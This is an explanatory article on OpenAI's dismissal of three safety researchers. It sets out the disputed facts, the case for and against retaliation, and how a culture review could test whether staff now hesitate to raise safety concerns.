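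On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. They deny being the source of the leak and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. The letter says that Korbak followed the policies in force at the time, while the company was still developing its rules for an investigation without precedent, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. It says that Wang had permission to read the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end her access, but it had not done so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. The letter asks OpenAI to keep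 its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

On October 9, OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly endorsed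 the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI later told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. Wang says the inbox is the only subject the company raised with her, so it is unclear what it objects to in her case.

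| | Agreed | Disputed | Not publicly known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leak | OpenAI investigated it and questioned the three | Whether any of them shared confidential information outside the company | Who gave the story to The Information |
| Outside contact | Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job and used Signal | Whether OpenAI's rules were clear | What the vanished messages contained |
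| The executive's email | Wang had access to the inbox | Whether she opened emails in it repeatedly | Which rule OpenAI thinks she broke |
| The decision | OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time | Whether their safety advocacy played any part | Who decided, and what evidence they had |

By early December 2026, none of the three appeared to have sued, and no regulator or board committee had published findings about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They wanted answers by November 13, but no reply appears to be public. The lawmakers could not compel one because their party was in the minority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's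 Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas on January 3, 2027, when they take control of both chambers.

### Testing the claim of retaliation

The researchers' case becomes easier to test when it is set out as an argument:

1. The three raised safety concerns.
2. The people who decided to dismiss them knew about those concerns.
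3. Colleagues who handled information in the same way, but had not raised concerns, kept their jobs.
4. The breaches that OpenAI alleges would not have led to dismissal on their own.
5. So the concerns contributed to the dismissals.

The argument can be strong without being conclusive, since a careless investigation could produce the same pattern. Balesni allows for this. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that the cause was a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In a California court, OpenAI would have to prove that the alleged breaches were sufficient, and a researcher would not have to prove otherwise.

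The three almost certainly raised concerns. While at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Dated messages and documents would show what each of them said inside the company and to whom. Dates are important because, after a dismissal, the employee has a reason to describe an old technical argument as a warning, and the employer has a reason to describe it as routine debate.

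Senior people evidently knew about at least some of this. Balesni posted a proposal by Greenblatt against less readable designs in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, and he says he discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member and a senior executive. However, whoever approved the dismissals may have seen only a file from the security team. The approval emails and their attachments would show whether that was the case. Even if the approver knew nothing, a hostile manager could have shaped the file, so an investigator would also ask who chose the three as suspects.

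OpenAI knew about the researchers' concerns, but that doesn't show that the concerns caused the dismissals. A post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi reproduces a message in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that the company allowed him to say so. OpenAI had put up with the three for months, and the dismissals followed a leak investigation, not a particular warning. This timing fits the company's account fairly well. It also fits the researchers' account, because the leak was about the subject on which Korbak and Balesni had been most outspoken, and an investigation would have given an annoyed manager an opportunity to dismiss them.

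The best evidence would come from comparing the three with colleagues. OpenAI's investigators questioned other people too, and their files would show whether anyone else had used Signal with outsiders and what happened to them. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose investigators found that 40 employees had used them with outside researchers, that eight of the 40 had openly criticised the company, and that it had dismissed two of the 40, both of them critics. If OpenAI had picked two of the 40 at random, the chance that both would be critics is about 3.6%:

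(8 × 7) ÷ (40 × 39) = 0.036

That would be suspicious but not decisive, because outspoken safety researchers probably talk to outsiders more often than other staff do, and about more sensitive subjects. An investigator would need to compare what people shared as well as which app they used.

Colleagues who raised concerns without breaking any rule are also a useful comparison. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slower pace of AI development. OpenAI has not dismissed most of them, so signing it was not enough to get someone dismissed. But the three dismissed researchers were far more active than a typical signatory, so this doesn't show how the company treats its most persistent critics.

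Earlier dismissals are harder to interpret. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI could cite his case as evidence that it enforces its rules consistently, and critics could cite it as evidence that it uses them against people who complain. The records of every leak case since 2024, including those about staff who had never objected, would help to show which is right.

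OpenAI holds the documents needed to judge whether the alleged breaches were serious enough for dismissal. These include the wording of each policy on the day of the alleged breach, any authorisation for Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, and records of the penalties other employees received for similar breaches. Wang's case may be the easiest to check, because the mail system's logs should show how many of the executive's messages she opened and when she reported it. Even so, her combined inbox may have made messages for the executive look like her own.

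The deleted Signal messages will be hard to recover, so the researchers and OpenAI have both lost the best evidence of whether they contained company secrets. A company can reasonably object to staff deleting messages about a sensitive investigation, whatever the messages said. But the deletion is not evidence that they contained secrets, because people who routinely use Signal's disappearing-messages setting lose innocent messages too.

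Korbak and OpenAI may disagree less about what led to his dismissal than about how to describe it. He says that OpenAI dismissed him for the way he talked to METR, and the company says that he mishandled information. Both could be referring to the same messages. Whether those messages were a normal part of a safety investigation or a breach of confidence depends on their content and on the rules at the time. Even if they were a normal part of an investigation, that might not help Korbak in court, since California law gives little protection to staff who talk to a private evaluator. The law could be more likely to protect the objections he raised inside the company.

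### Why an employer may keep its evidence private

OpenAI's silence about the details is not good evidence that the company has something to hide, though it looks bad. Publicly accusing a named employee can damage their career and invite a defamation suit. Lawyers normally advise saying little while former staff might still sue. Describing the mishandled information exactly could also reveal it, or show the real leaker how far the investigators had got.

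OpenAI also had grounds to worry about security. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that, even before ChatGPT launched, some OpenAI staff had told managers and the board that internal secrets were poorly protected. On October 13 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. That case has no known connection with the three researchers, but it makes strict enforcement easier to understand.

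These reasons justify silence towards the public much better than silence towards the researchers. A company reveals few secrets by telling an employee in writing which rule she broke and when, although it might have to omit how it learned of the breach. Balesni invited OpenAI to send any specific concerns to the three directly. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a "board-level memo" that the company had never raised with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

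As a middle course, the Safety and Security Committee could appoint an outside lawyer who did not advise OpenAI on the dismissals to review the evidence in confidence. The lawyer would read the file, hear the researchers, and publish only whether the evidence supports OpenAI's stated reasons. The three researchers could remove the privacy objection by agreeing in writing to the disclosure of their personnel records.

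Employers also have a less respectable reason to be vague about dismissals, which is to protect their reputation. According to the post on thezvi, OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it had fired him for, and this made the company look worse. After such an episode, an employer may give less detail the next time it fires someone, and the remaining staff then have to guess what to avoid.

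### How a justified dismissal can silence colleagues

Suppose OpenAI's account is entirely correct. A safety researcher who still works there knows that three outspoken colleagues have gone, that two of them spent much of their time talking to outsiders, and that the company hasn't said exactly what they did. She thinks there is a 70% chance that OpenAI had good reasons and a 30% chance that it dismisses people for talking to outside safety groups. If she trusts the company and is wrong, she loses her salary and shares. A 30% chance of that is more than enough to make her cancel a call with an assessor, even though a court would find retaliation only if it was more likely than not.

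A detailed explanation would reduce the fear, because staff would know which rule to follow. If OpenAI showed that someone had sent a model design to a person with no right to see it, most researchers would conclude that they were safe as long as they didn't do the same. They learn much less from the phrase "mishandled sensitive information", since almost everything at a frontier developer is sensitive. Researchers who don't know where the limit is will tend to hold back even some information they are allowed to share.

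OpenAI is entitled to discourage leaks of its designs, and a fall in leaks would mean that the dismissals had worked as intended. But the dismissals do harm if they also discourage staff from doing things the company says it wants, such as disagreeing with managers or answering an assessor's questions. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really happening. If she is right, an assessor could get all the access OpenAI has promised and still hear little from the people who know most.

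OpenAI's endorsement of the three recommendations is unlikely to reassure many employees because, as the post on thezvi argues, the company would have expressed support for open dialogue whether or not it meant it. Staff would learn more from a step that OpenAI would be less likely to take if it were insincere, such as promoting a well-known internal critic or setting clear rules that let researchers contact outside groups without asking first.

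### What a culture review could establish

A culture reviewer could learn a good deal about OpenAI from this episode without ruling on whether it retaliated against anyone. Reviews usually leave out such rulings, and the same reasons apply here.

The review would start with the rules on outside contact. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that the company was writing some of them during the METR investigation. Reviewers could collect every version with its date, then ask 20 randomly chosen researchers about a few short cases, such as whether they may arrange a meeting with METR over Signal, or send an outside researcher a proposal after removing the company's secrets. The rule is clear if 18 of the 20 agree on each answer and the policy supports them, but not if they split evenly, however well written the policy is. OpenAI remarked that it had not approved Signal,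 but some staff will assume that they may use any tool the company hasn't forbidden. Researchers who have just seen three dismissals may answer more cautiously than they would have in August, so the reviewers should also look at what people did that summer.

To judge whether the process was fair, reviewers could also check whether the three knew the allegations before the final meeting, could answer them, were free to refuse to unlock their phones, and could appeal. They could also check whether anyone who had argued with Korbak about METR's access took part in the decision, since the scope of that access had caused friction inside the company. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI told staff and the public it had carried out a "thorough investigation". OpenAI could have gathered evidence thoroughly without giving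 the three a proper chance to respond. Most American employers can legally dismiss people without giving a reason, so staff may think even a lawful process was arbitrary.

How OpenAI treated other people who raised concerns would also be relevant. The House Democrats' October letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. A reviewer could find out whether anyone gave the two employees a fuller answer, and compare their later appraisals and duties with those of similar colleagues. State attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve records of the attack and protect staff from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney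 General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, so the relevant messages should still exist.

It is harder to establish whether colleagues now speak less. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account may well be accurate, but people who contact a dismissed friend are probably more worried than the average employee. Some staff are still talking. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes an Axios report from November, based on more than two dozen sources, in which unnamed employees of both companies warned about unreleased models. If researchers who used to object under their own names now speak only anonymously to journalists, the amount of criticism may be unchanged, but managers can no longer ask the critics what they have seen.

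To estimate the effect of the dismissals, reviewers could compare the number of written safety objections and contacts with approved outsiders in the months before and after October 1. They would have to adjust for the amount of work, because OpenAI paused much of the training and testing of its most capable models in late September. If objections fell from 60 a month to 30 while test runs fell from 200 to 100, the rate would be unchanged at 0.3 objections per run. The spring of 2026 would be a better baseline than the months just after the Hugging Face attack, when people were unusually alarmed and some decline was likely to follow anyway. Figures from another developer over the same period would help separate the effect of the dismissals from industry-wide changes.

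Counts can't show why someone kept quiet, so reviewers would also need confidential interviews. The most useful question would be whether, since October, people had decided not to raise a concern they would have raised in the summer, and what it was.
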